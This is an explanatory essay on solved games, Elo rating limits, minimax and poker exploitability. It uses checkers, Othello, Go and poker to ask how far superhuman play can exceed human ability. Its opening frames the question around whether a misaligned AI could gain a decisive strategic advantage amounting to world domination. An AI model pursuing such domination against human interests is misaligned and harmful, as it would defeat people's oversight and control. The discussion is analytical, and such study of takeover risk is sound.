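# What solved games and engine strength curves show about the limits of superhuman strategic advantage

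## What do "solved", "perfect play" and "Elo" mean?

Board games such as checkers, chess and Go have served as test cases for artificial intelligence since the 1950s. They are the one field where researchers can compare machines far stronger than any person with each other, with human experts and, in some games, with provably perfect play. That record bears on whether a player must solve a domain to dominate it, or can dominate it well before solving it. In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) called a game "practically" solved once a program plays better than every human but not perfectly, and "provably" solved once somebody has proved the result of perfect play and found a strategy that achieves it. Their checkers program, Chinook, had by then lost only one of its last 242 games against the world's strongest players, but nobody had yet provably solved checkers.

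The question matters outside games because people dispute whether a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could gain a decisive strategic advantage over humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used that term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Whether an AI system could gain such a lead depends partly on how far it is possible to surpass human ability, which we can measure at least partly in games.

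### Game value and the grades of solution

In a two-player game with no chance or hidden information, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every position has a game value, meaning the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly. The rules fix the value of every final position, and the other values follow by working backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Otherwise it is drawn.

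Perfect play never turns a won position into a draw or loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Because the value of each position is worked out backward from the end of the game, a move can keep or lower that value for the player who makes it, but never raise it. So if a game is a draw from the start, a player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake.

Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, defined three grades of solution, which the field still uses:

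- A game is ultra-weakly solved when somebody has proved the value of the starting position.
- It is weakly solved when there is also a strategy, for both sides, that secures at least that value from the start whatever the opponent does.
- It is strongly solved when there is a strategy that achieves the value of every legal position, including positions that only arise after bad moves.

Tic-tac-toe shows how the grades differ. Knowing only that perfect play leads to a draw is an ultra-weak solution, which doesn't help anyone play. A weak solution guarantees at least a draw in every game. But if the first player opens in a corner and the opponent answers anywhere except the centre, the first player can force a win. A program with only a weak solution may miss that win and draw, while one with a strong solution will always take it. Allis's example of an ultra-weak solution in a less trivial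 game is Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy, because an extra move never hurts. The second player therefore can't have one, and since Hex cannot end in a draw, the first player must have one, though the argument doesn't show how to find it.

Allis required that the strategy for a weakly or strongly solved game run on reasonable resources, by which he meant something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this condition, chess would already count as solved, because a program that searched every line to the end would play perfectly, even though in practice it would never finish.

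A weak solution can take far less computation than a strong one. To prove that a position is won, one needs only a single winning move at each of the winner's turns, along with an answer to every reply by the other side. Schaeffer and Lake estimated that checkers has somewhat under 10^18 positions that could plausibly come up in play, and that in the best case a proof might need to visit only about the square root of that number, 10^9. They acknowledged that the hard part is identifying which positions those are.

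In the broad sense, a game is solved if someone has proved its value. Usage is often stricter. Allis counted a game as solved only if it was at least weakly solved, and Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, notes that announcements of a solution typically mean that the game has been weakly solved.

None of these grades guarantees dominance. A program with a weak solution to tic-tac-toe could draw every game it plays, even against a small child. Allis observed that when a game is a win for one side, a weak solution does not guarantee any skill on the losing side. Schaeffer and Lake therefore proposed a fourth grade, the ultra-strong solution, which adds a strategy for improving one's chances of doing better than the game value against an opponent who makes mistakes. In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves preserve the draw, so a perfect player may choose any of them. But only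 one of the eight replies to a corner opening holds the draw, while four of the eight replies to a centre opening do. Against someone who replies at random, the corner therefore yields a won position seven times in eight and the centre only half the time. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) presents a program that applies this idea to an old board game whose value is a draw. Among moves of equal value, the program chooses those that give a fallible opponent more chances to go wrong, and it is more likely to beat the game value than a program that picks among those moves at random.

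### The Elo formula

For games that nobody has solved, the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. Ratings predict an expected score, the average number of points per game when a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If player A has a rating lead of D points over player B, the formula for A's expected score is

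E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or 0.64. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Rating lead | Ratio of expected scores | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's points in 100 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 | 36 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

Each 400 points of Elo lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. The first 400 add 41 points per hundred games to that player's score, and the next 400 add 8.

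Different mixes of wins, draws and losses can produce the same expected score. A score of 0.64 over 100 games could be 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. The formula gives both a 100-point lead, although in the second case the weaker player never wins. Since every draw pulls the score toward one half, frequent draws also bring strong players' ratings closer together.

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone on a list would change no prediction. This is why FIDE's regulations (2023) call the scale arbitrary. A rating describes results within a pool of players who have met each other, directly or through common opponents. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, found that the formula also becomes less accurate across large rating gaps. If it were exact, the gaps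 between neighbours on a ladder of players would add up to the gap implied by a match between the top and bottom players. In their experiments with several games, the two figures disagreed.

The Elo formula also errs in different directions for people and for chess programs, called engines. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compared predictions with results in about 2.1 million games between humans, nearly all of them serious tournament players, and nearly 100,000 games between engines. Much weaker players score better than the formula predicts in human games and worse in engine games. In Berg's fitted model, a human rated 2,400 playing White against Magnus Carlsen, rated 2,872, gets the results of a player rated 2,573, which is an expected score of about 0.15 instead of the plain formula's 0.06. Part of the difference comes from the advantage of moving first,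 worth around 35 rating points, and Berg cautions that the estimate may be less accurate for a player as extreme as Carlsen. Still, a gap of several hundred points does not seem to mean quite the same thing for humans as for engines.

So ratings on human and engine lists cannot be compared directly. As of November 2026, one prominent engine list rates Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine, at about 3,650. Carlsen's peak on the human list, the highest ever, is 2,882. The difference is 768 points, from which the formula would predict that Carlsen scores a bit over one point in a hundred games. No body of games supports that number. The *Fritz 21 Handbook*, ChessBase's manual for its chess program, notes that engine ratings are based purely on games between computers. Swedish testers did calibrate their engine list against human players in 2000, when the best programs and the best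 people were close enough in strength for such games to be informative. Once one side wins nearly every game, testers learn very little about the size of the gap from further games.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine combines search with evaluation. From the current position, it builds a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. Where the search stops, an evaluation function gives each position a score that estimates which side is better. The engine passes these scores back up the tree, assuming each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the best resulting score. Chinook's evaluation was a weighted sum of 25 features, which its programmers worked out in long discussions with a checkers expert. Stockfish has relied entirely on a neural network for evaluation since 2023. When few pieces remain, many engines can also look up the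 result in a database. In chess, this database is called a tablebase, and it gives the proven result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces.

More computing power mostly lets a program search deeper. If each further ply (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by b, a search d plies deep examines about b^d positions. Doubling the computing power or thinking time then adds log 2 / log b plies. If b is 4, each doubling adds half a ply. Depth helps because the evaluation is only an estimate, and trouble may lie just past the point where the search stopped. According to Schaeffer and Lake, Chinook's rare losses came when an opponent got it out of its library of prepared openings early, into a position whose strategic point lay more than about 25 plies away, and its evaluation lacked the knowledge to compensate. A search that reached the end of every line would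 need no evaluation and would produce perfect play.

### Three limits that people call a ceiling

Perfect play is the limit set by a game's rules, regardless of how well anyone has played. Many adults reach it in tic-tac-toe. In chess, nobody has proved whether perfect play from the starting position leads to a win, loss or draw, so we can only estimate how far players are from the limit.

The rating scale has a limit of a different kind, which concerns measurement. On paper the scale is open at the top, because E approaches 1 without ever getting there. Turned around to give the lead from the score, the formula becomes

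D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

and this has no finite value when E is 1. A player who scores 99.5 out of 100 comes out about 920 points ahead. One who scores 100 out of 100 is ahead by some amount that the match cannot determine; FIDE's regulations call the figure for a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and print a notional one. Rating officials have had to patch this end of the scale by hand. In the example worked through in ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, a grandmaster rated 2,650 faces a player rated 1,900. FIDE's conversion table puts the grandmaster's expected score at exactly 100%, so a win earns nothing, whereas the formula above gives 0.987. For years FIDE softened the problem by counting any gap above 400 points as 400, a rule it amended in October 2025 for players rated 2,650 and above. None of this has any bearing on how well anyone plays. A rating curve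 can flatten while the players go on making fewer mistakes.

Another limit applies to the edge a player can have over one particular weaker opponent, and it is probably the most relevant to the question of dominance. This limit depends on the opponent's mistakes. In tic-tac-toe, even the most powerful computer can only draw against an adult who knows the game, but it wins most of the time against a player who replies at random. The technical measure is the opponent's exploitability, which is how much their strategy loses, relative to the game value, against the strategy best suited to beat it. Perfect play doesn't always achieve this maximum. For example, a perfect player may open in the centre, which gives the random player fewer chances to go wrong than a corner opening would. An imperfect player who is good at predicting what people overlook could well score more against them than a perfect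 player who treats all drawn moves as equal.

These limits can be far apart. An engine may still make many mistakes by the standard of perfect play and yet score nearly every possible point against a grandmaster. If it then improves, its results will improve against other engines but hardly at all against the grandmaster. For the improvement to show against the grandmaster, the engine has to give odds, a handicap in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, less time or a worse position.

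## Did machines have to solve a game before they could dominate it?

Machines usually did not have to solve a game before they could dominate it. Programs passed the best humans at checkers and Othello more than a decade before anyone solved those games. They also passed the best humans at chess and Go, which remain unsolved. Connect Four is an exception because it is small enough that people had solved it by 1988.

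| Game | Possible positions | Machines pass the best humans | Solved | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | no landmark match | 1988 (first player wins) | – |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 1994 (title), 1996 (clear lead) | 2007 (draw) | 11 to 13 |
| Othello | about 10^28 | 1997 | 2023 (draw) | 26 |
| Chess | 10^40 to 10^50 | 1997 (match), 2006 (clear lead) | no | 20 to 29 so far |
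| Go, 19×19 board | up to 10^172 | 2016 | no | 10 so far |

The counts for Othello and chess are estimates. The count for Go, 3^361, includes every arrangement of black stones, white stones and empty points, legal or not.

A single match is only a rough guide to when machines took the lead, so checkers and chess have two dates each. In 1992 Chinook lost narrowly to the checkers world champion, Marion Tinsley. In their 1994 rematch, Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws. According to IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved*, this made Chinook the first program to win a world championship against a human in any game, though it had won no games in the match. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) judged in *Checkers Is Solved* that by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than every human player.

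IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the history of game programs, Sturtevant argues that Kasparov was still the better player. Kasparov won the first game, and he resigned the second in a position he could have drawn, though nobody noticed the draw at the time. Sturtevant says humans stopped being competitive around 2006, when Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary personal computer, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

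Machines overtook humans faster in Go than in the other games. Moseman (2012), in *How Human Brains Outwit Supercomputers*, reported that the best humans almost always beat the strongest Go programs, even after giving the programs a large handicap. Four years later, as Epstein recounts, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to defeat a professional of the top rank, 9-dan. Progress on solving Go had almost nothing to do with this. The full board has 361 points, but the largest boards with proven values had 30 in 2009 and still had 30 in October 2026, when Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, published values for 23 more boards under a stricter rule against repeating positions.

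In Connect Four, the solution came first because the game is easy in two respects. Schaeffer's team rated it low in both the number of positions and the difficulty of choosing good moves. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) reports that James Allen solved the game in 1988 and that Victor Allis published an independent solution 15 days later. The first player wins by starting in the centre, although against the best defence the win comes only with the 41st of the 42 discs. Böck has since computed the result of every position, which took 47 hours on one processor core and filled 89.6 gigabytes.

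Other solutions from 2025 and 2026 concern small games or small boards. In *Collapsi is strongly solved*, Young (2025) analysed a game that was released the same year and lasts at most 14 plies. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) covers a reduced version of a single-player puzzle. Games this small can be solved before there are any human experts to overtake.

People have often mistaken strong play for a solution. In 1962 a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won a game against a capable amateur, Robert Nealey. Nealey won the rematch, and human champions beat the program easily in 1966. Sturtevant found several later claims that computers had mastered the game. For example, *Omni* magazine wrote in 1979 that computers had been unbeatable at checkers for several years, but at that point they had neither solved the game nor come to dominate it.

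Partial solutions contributed to dominance in some games. In 1994 Chinook could look up the proven result of many positions with eight or fewer pieces. Sturtevant shows a checkers position that human analysts had considered a win for about a century, but that Chinook identified as a draw with a single look-up. Deep Blue had a database for endings with up to five pieces, and sometimes six. AlphaGo had no endgame database, so at least in Go a program could overtake people without one.

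### How the checkers proof worked

Schaeffer's team worked from both the start and the end of the game because they had ruled out two more direct routes to a solution. Storing the result of all 5 × 10^20 positions would have taken about 10^18 bytes, even with excellent compression. Searching forward from the opening to the end of every relevant line would have required visiting about 10^21 positions, even on very optimistic assumptions.

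The backward half began with positions that have one piece on the board, which are wins for the side that owns it. The team then took all positions with two pieces. A capture there leads to a one-piece position with a known result, and any other move leads to another two-piece position. The program worked out the two-piece results step by step from the known ones. If neither side could force a win, the position was a draw. The team repeated this for three pieces, then four, and so on.

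Building the databases for up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996. The project then stopped because the rest of the problem was still too hard. In 2001, faster computers redid those seven years of work in a month, and the team resumed the project. By 2005 it had the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Other researchers found that the winning side in one of these positions needs 279 plies to demonstrate the win.

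Checkers starts with 24 pieces, so the forward half had to connect the opening with positions 14 captures away. A program called the proof-tree manager kept track of the lines still to be settled and sent individual positions to other computers. Each computer first ran Chinook's ordinary search for about 15 seconds, looking 17 to 23 plies ahead. If this proved nothing, the computer spent another 100 seconds on proof-number search, a method that keeps expanding whichever position seems to need the least further work to settle. A line was finished once it reached the databases, which happened fairly soon because players must capture whenever they can.

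The manager also used Chinook's estimates to choose which positions to work on. It first completed a provisional proof by treating every position with a sufficiently lopsided score as won or lost. Then it raised the threshold, which left some of those positions unresolved again, and repaired the proof. It repeated this until no assumptions remained.

To prove that checkers is a draw, the team had to show that Black, who moves first, can avoid losing but cannot force a win. Black has seven opening moves. For one of them, 9–13 (the numbers refer to squares), the proof shows that Black can at least draw against each of White's seven replies, and can do no better than a draw against one of them, 22–17. For each of the other six opening moves, the proof needed only one White reply that stops Black from winning. In total, it had to cover 19 of about 300 possible three-move sequences.

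The stored tree holds about 10^7 positions, and each represents a search of roughly 10^7 more, so the forward search covered about 10^14 positions, or one in five million of those in the game. Much of this work turned out to be unnecessary, though nobody could have known in advance which positions the proof would need. The manager sent out about 15.1 million positions, but the smallest proof that the team could extract afterwards used only 3.3 million.

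A program with this proof never loses from the starting position. But if its opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof may not contain the winning reply, so checkers is only weakly solved.

### What the Othello proof did differently

Logistello was far from solving Othello when it beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none in August 1997. Michael Buro developed the program alone over five years and tuned the roughly 1.5 million parameters of its evaluation function on games it played against itself.

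Schaeffer's team predicted in 2007 that Othello would be the next popular game to be solved, and *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that it is a draw. Endgame databases suit checkers because captures empty the board, and comparatively few positions have only a handful of pieces. Othello discs stay on the board and change colour, so late positions are very numerous, though each is quick to search because few moves remain. Takizawa therefore used forward search throughout and built no endgame databases.

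Othello starts with 60 empty squares. Takizawa first listed the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations as one. Edax, a strong existing program, spent ten seconds estimating the value of each, and longer on the close ones. From these Takizawa chose 2,587 positions whose estimated values, if correct, would together prove the draw. To check the estimates, Takizawa followed the 2,587 positions down to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and had a modified version of Edax search each of those to the end of the game. All 2,587 estimates were good enough for the proof.

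The Othello search visited about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, roughly ten thousand times as many as the forward search in checkers, but only about one in 6.5 billion of the positions in Othello.

Takizawa describes the Othello result as just above the threshold for a weak solution. The perfect player consults a table until only 36 squares are empty and then uses Edax, which needs a lot of computation for some positions. The program is also not guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's blunders. Takizawa considers a strong solution intractable.

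*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposed a grade between weak and strong solutions. A semi-strong solution gives the best move in every position that can arise while the program follows its perfect strategy, however badly the opponent plays. The program therefore takes every win the opponent allows but, unlike one with an ultra-strong solution, is not designed to set traps. Using the existing strong solution of Connect Four to order the moves ideally, Takizawa estimated that a weak solution requires 96 million positions and a semi-strong one 499 million, compared with 4.5 trillion for a strong one. For Othello, Takizawa has constructed a semi-strong solution only on a 6×6 board, where it required 32 times as many positions as a weak one.

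### Why a proof costs more than a win

A proof has to cover every reply the opponent could make. If each position has b legal moves and a game lasts d plies, the opponent moves d/2 times, so the proof covers about b^(d/2) lines of play even when the search always tries the right move first. In an actual game, the program has to find only d/2 moves, because the opponent makes just one reply each turn.

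Those moves don't have to be perfect either, whereas one missing reply leaves a proof incomplete. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could examine about 3.6 × 10^10 positions in three minutes, less than one part in 10^29 of the positions in chess. That was enough because Deep Blue only had to find better moves than Kasparov over the match as a whole, which it won despite losing a game.

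A player also saves effort by ignoring moves that look hopeless, but a proof cannot ignore the opponent's moves for that reason. Much of Takizawa's computation went into Othello positions in which one side already had a clear advantage. Some of these took especially long, possibly because Edax's estimates are poor for positions that rarely come up in real games. Go provides a more extreme case. Almost any Go player would immediately dismiss a move that fills one of their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. On a 1×12 board, however, Kharma and Schintke's solver found Black's win only after they let it consider such moves for Black.

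The exact rules also matter more to a proof. On a 4×7 Go board, Black captures everything and wins by 28 points if the rules ban only the immediate recapture of a single stone, known as a ko. Kharma and Schintke showed that Black wins by only 12 if the rules ban every repetition of an earlier board position. A strong player could probably adapt easily, but the solution for the first set of rules doesn't hold under the second.

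In September 2026 Elon Musk and Chess.com argued publicly about whether anyone will solve chess. *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* (Gomez, 2026) reports Musk's argument that computers will solve the game one day because very few chess moves are "not utterly stupid". That is a good reason to expect computers to play well, but a weaker reason to expect a solution, since a proof must also answer the opponent's stupid moves. Chess.com replied that solving chess means mapping every possible game, and that there are far more possible games than atoms in the observable universe. But a solution does not require mapping every game, because different games pass through the same positions, and a weak solution can skip nearly all of those positions.

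The checkers and Othello proofs allow a crude guess at how large a search chess would need. The forward search in checkers visited about 5,000 times the square root of the number of positions in the game, and the Othello search about 15,000 times. If the factor for chess were 10,000, a proof would require between 10^24 and 10^29 positions, or at least 600,000 times as many as Othello. Schaeffer told Moseman in 2012 that he could not solve chess even with a million computers running around the clock. Takizawa speculates that chess may be the next major game to be weakly solved, but thinks it might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as more computing power. It is hard to predict when that might happen, and a mathematical shortcut, like the argument that shows who wins Hex without any search, would make the guess irrelevant.

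Complexity theorists study the difficulty of solving these games more generally, by examining how the work of deciding who wins from a given position grows with n on an n × n board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete for chess without the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under rules that ban only the immediate recapture of a ko, and for checkers in 1984. The Go proof does not carry over to rules that ban all repetition.

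A problem is EXPTIME-complete if an algorithm can solve it in exponential time and it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably take more than polynomial time, meaning that the work outgrows every fixed power of n, so these games must too. Unlike many hardness results, this one does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

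The theorem implies little about any particular board, though. Checkers belongs to this class, yet the ordinary 8×8 game was solved in 2007. It also concerns exact answers for every position, so the theorem places no limit on how well a program can play against people.

### Could a near-perfect human hold out?

Tinsley's six draws suggest a different reading of this history. Since checkers is a draw with perfect play, a person who never makes a losing mistake can draw against any machine, including a perfect one. Tinsley came close to that standard. He lost three games between 1950 and 1991, and Schaeffer described him to Moseman as "as close to perfection as you could imagine in a human". Chinook, his opponent in 1994, was strong. According to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*, it ran on 16 processors, exceptional hardware for the time, and looked at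 least 19 plies ahead on every move.

I would not be accurate to call this a demonstration that machines cannot beat such a player, because six games are very few.

If Chinook had won each game against Tinsley with probability p and drawn the rest, the chance of six straight draws would have been (1 − p)^6, which is still about 5% for p = 0.39. The match is therefore compatible with Chinook being no stronger than Tinsley, but also, just barely, with Chinook winning more than a third of their games in the long run, a lead of roughly 140 Elo points.

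Tinsley was also far better than other human players, so his results are weak evidence of how they would have fared. Chinook lost only one of its 242 games against the strongest of them up to 1996, so they could hardly ever beat it, though that figure doesn't show how often they drew.

Othello shows more clearly how much protection a drawn game offers. Its value is also a draw, so Murakami could in principle have held Logistello in every game, but he lost all six. The sample is as small as Tinsley's, and by the same arithmetic Murakami might have avoided defeat in up to 39% of games over a longer match. Even at that rate, the world champion would still have lost most games to a program, 26 years before Othello was solved. Othello experts had predicted the draw before Takizawa proved it, but a player who expects a draw still has to find the moves that secure it.

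## What limits how badly a player can be beaten?

Game theory places one strict limit on how badly a player can be beaten, and Tinsley's draws and Murakami's losses both fall within it. In a two-player zero-sum game, where each side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can average more than the game value plus the player's own exploitability. The opponent's intelligence does not change this limit and only affects how close the opponent comes to reaching it.

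### The minimax theorem

The limit follows from the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1928. Suppose A and B play a game with finitely many possible moves. If A has to announce a strategy first, B can pick whichever reply is worst for A. Announcing first is often a handicap when strategies can't include randomness, since anyone who announces "rock" will lose to paper. Von Neumann proved that the handicap disappears when players can choose moves at random and announce only the probabilities, such as raising with a certain poker hand one time in three.

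In symbols, let u(σ, τ) be A's average payoff when A uses strategy σ and B uses strategy τ. Then

max_σ min_τ u(σ, τ) = min_τ max_σ u(σ, τ) = v

where v is the game value for A, and −v is the value for B. In games without chance or hidden information, such as chess, the players don't need randomness.

B's best response to σ is the strategy that holds A to the lowest possible average. The exploitability of σ is the distance from the game value down to that average, which Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, writes in essentially this form:

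ε(σ) = v − min_τ u(σ, τ)

So A averages at least v − ε(σ) against every strategy B could use, including any that B would choose with unlimited computing power. If ε(σ) is zero, A is playing perfectly. When both players play perfectly, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to check by hand. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so that the game value is 0. Suppose A throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. B has three simple replies:

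| B always throws | From A's rocks | From A's papers | From A's scissors | B's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

If B mixes these replies, the result is a weighted average of the last column, so B can't do better than always throwing paper. A's exploitability is therefore 0.25. Any opponent who notices that paper works can win an average of 0.25 per game from A, and greater skill can't increase that. If A instead throws each option a third of the time, every reply wins, draws and loses equally often, so no strategy gives B an advantage.

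This works only if A is unpredictable. If A tries to throw at random but falls into habits, A is not playing the even mix, and a sharp B may spot habits that a dull one would miss. More intelligence helps B in that case, but only by finding errors that A is already making.

In chess, exploitability hardly distinguishes between players. Suppose chess is a draw with perfect play, and an engine always plays the same move in a given position. If an opponent can steer it into even one losing line, an opponent who knows that line can win every game, so the engine is as exploitable as a beginner. Exploitability ignores how hard the line is to find. In practice, that difficulty protects strong engines, though not always, as attacks on superhuman Go programs have shown. Exploitability distinguishes poker players better because they win and lose by varying amounts.

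### A near-perfect poker player

Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reported that the game had been "essentially weakly solved". Apart from trivial games, no competitively played game with hidden information had been solved before.

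The game has about 3 × 10^17 possible states, fewer than checkers, but simply working backwards can't solve it. The best action depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on how the opponent would have played every other hand up to that point. A perfect player also has to bluff some of the time. The solution is therefore a list of probabilities for each decision, and the game value is an average over many hands.

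The team used counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program learns by playing against itself. For each action at each decision point, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual play. The program then chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regret.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the program throws scissors and loses to rock. Paper would have won 1 instead of losing 1, so the regret for paper rises by 2. Rock would have drawn, so the regret for rock rises by 1. On the next round the program throws paper with probability two thirds and rock with probability one third. As two copies of the program keep playing, their average strategies approach an even mix of the three moves. The poker version does the same at every decision point, and weights each regret by how likely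 the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead there.

Oskari Tammelin, a member of the team, had found a faster variant called CFR+. He was a hobbyist at the time, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that has looked bad for a long time is used again as soon as it proves useful. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) describes and repairs a gap in the original proof that CFR+ converges. The proof relied on a theorem that assumes both copies update at once, but CFR+ updates them in turn. The poker result didn't depend on the proof, because the team measured the exploitability of the finished strategy directly.

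Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) give the details in an extended version of the paper. Merging equivalent situations left about 1.4 × 10^13 decision points, a thousand times more than in any game of this type solved before. The computation made 1,579 passes through the game over 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores. The team named the resulting program Cepheus.

Poker players measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. The poker figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, unless stated otherwise. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986. The computation also showed that the dealer's advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7. Even a perfect player loses that much on average when the opponent deals, so the limit on losses includes the game value. Players take turns dealing, so the advantage cancels out over a match.

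To decide whether 0.986 was small enough, the team imagined a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, and always uses the best response to Cepheus. Luck gives a single hand a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. To be 95% confident that Cepheus isn't perfect, this person would need an edge of about 1.64 × 0.64, or 1.05 thousandths per hand. The actual edge of 0.986 is slightly less, and after 70 years there would still be about a 6% chance that the person was behind.

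This standard is looser than the one for checkers, where the proof leaves no error, but the difference hardly matters to anyone playing against Cepheus.

### Strong programs with large holes

*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) reported the first exact measurements of how exploitable the earlier poker programs were in the full game. A player who always folds has an exploitability of 750, and one who always raises has 3,698. Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition ranged from 135 to 422. For comparison, a strong professional aims to win about 50 from weaker players.

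Bowling and colleagues later compared the exploitability of several programs with how much they actually lost to Cepheus:

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polaris (2007) | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris (2008) | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean (2009) | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean (2011) | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008, the first meaningful match a program had won against professionals at this game. Yet an ideal opponent could have won 235 from the 2008 program, nearly five times what a professional hopes to win. Johanson's team thought it unlikely that an opponent who didn't know a program's full strategy in advance could win anywhere near the maximum.

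The gap is much wider in no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, studied programs whose top three had finished that year's competition within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of each other. They wrote a simple opponent that could query a program's strategy. It used the program's actions to work out how likely each possible hand was, then chose its own best action assuming nobody would bet again. It won more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand from every competition program they tested, more than four times what those programs would have lost by folding every hand.

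A more intelligent opponent would not change any of these numbers. They depend on the errors in the weaker side's strategy, and a player who removes those errors becomes safe against everyone. This is reassuring only for players whose errors are small. There is no exact figure for human exploitability, but an opponent's average winnings give a lower bound. After 2015, thousands of people played Cepheus online. Among the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, the best fifth lost 87 and the worst fifth 225. The team ranked players on half of their hands and measured losses on the other half, so that luck wouldn't decide who counted as good. If the ratio for Polaris is any guide, an opponent who knew these players' habits could have won several times more. Top professionals would presumably have lost less than these website visitors.

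### Perfect play leaves winnings behind

Cepheus won less than a tenth of what it could have won from Polaris because it isn't designed to exploit its opponents' mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move equally often only breaks even on average against a player who always throws rock. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of error in poker. A perfect opponent automatically profits when a player chooses a bad action, but gains nothing when a player chooses reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies. For instance, a player who bluffs too often loses nothing to a perfect opponent, though an opponent who noticed the pattern could profit from it.

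GTO Wizard AI, a near-perfect program, does not try to adapt to its opponents. In March 2026 it played no-limit hold'em against general-purpose language models, and the best of them, GPT-5.3, lost 160. GTO Wizard's researchers think the models are probably far more exploitable than their losses suggest, because they rarely vary their play and so reveal what cards they hold. In 2022 the same program beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer competition, by 194. That is a very large margin in poker, but only about a twentieth of what Lisý and Bowling's opponent had won from the 2016 version of Slumbot.

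Programs that approximate an equilibrium tend to win only slightly against weak opponents (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021). Programs that look for weaknesses can do better. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to study an opponent's earlier hands in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. Against a set of flawed players, such as a "maniac" who nearly always raises, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand, compared with 0.54 when it couldn't see the earlier hands. It did about equally well against flawed players it hadn't met in training, and it came close to breaking even against a perfect strategy. It won little from very cautious opponents. Nearly all the opponents had fixed habits, so the experiment doesn't show how the program would do against someone who sets traps.

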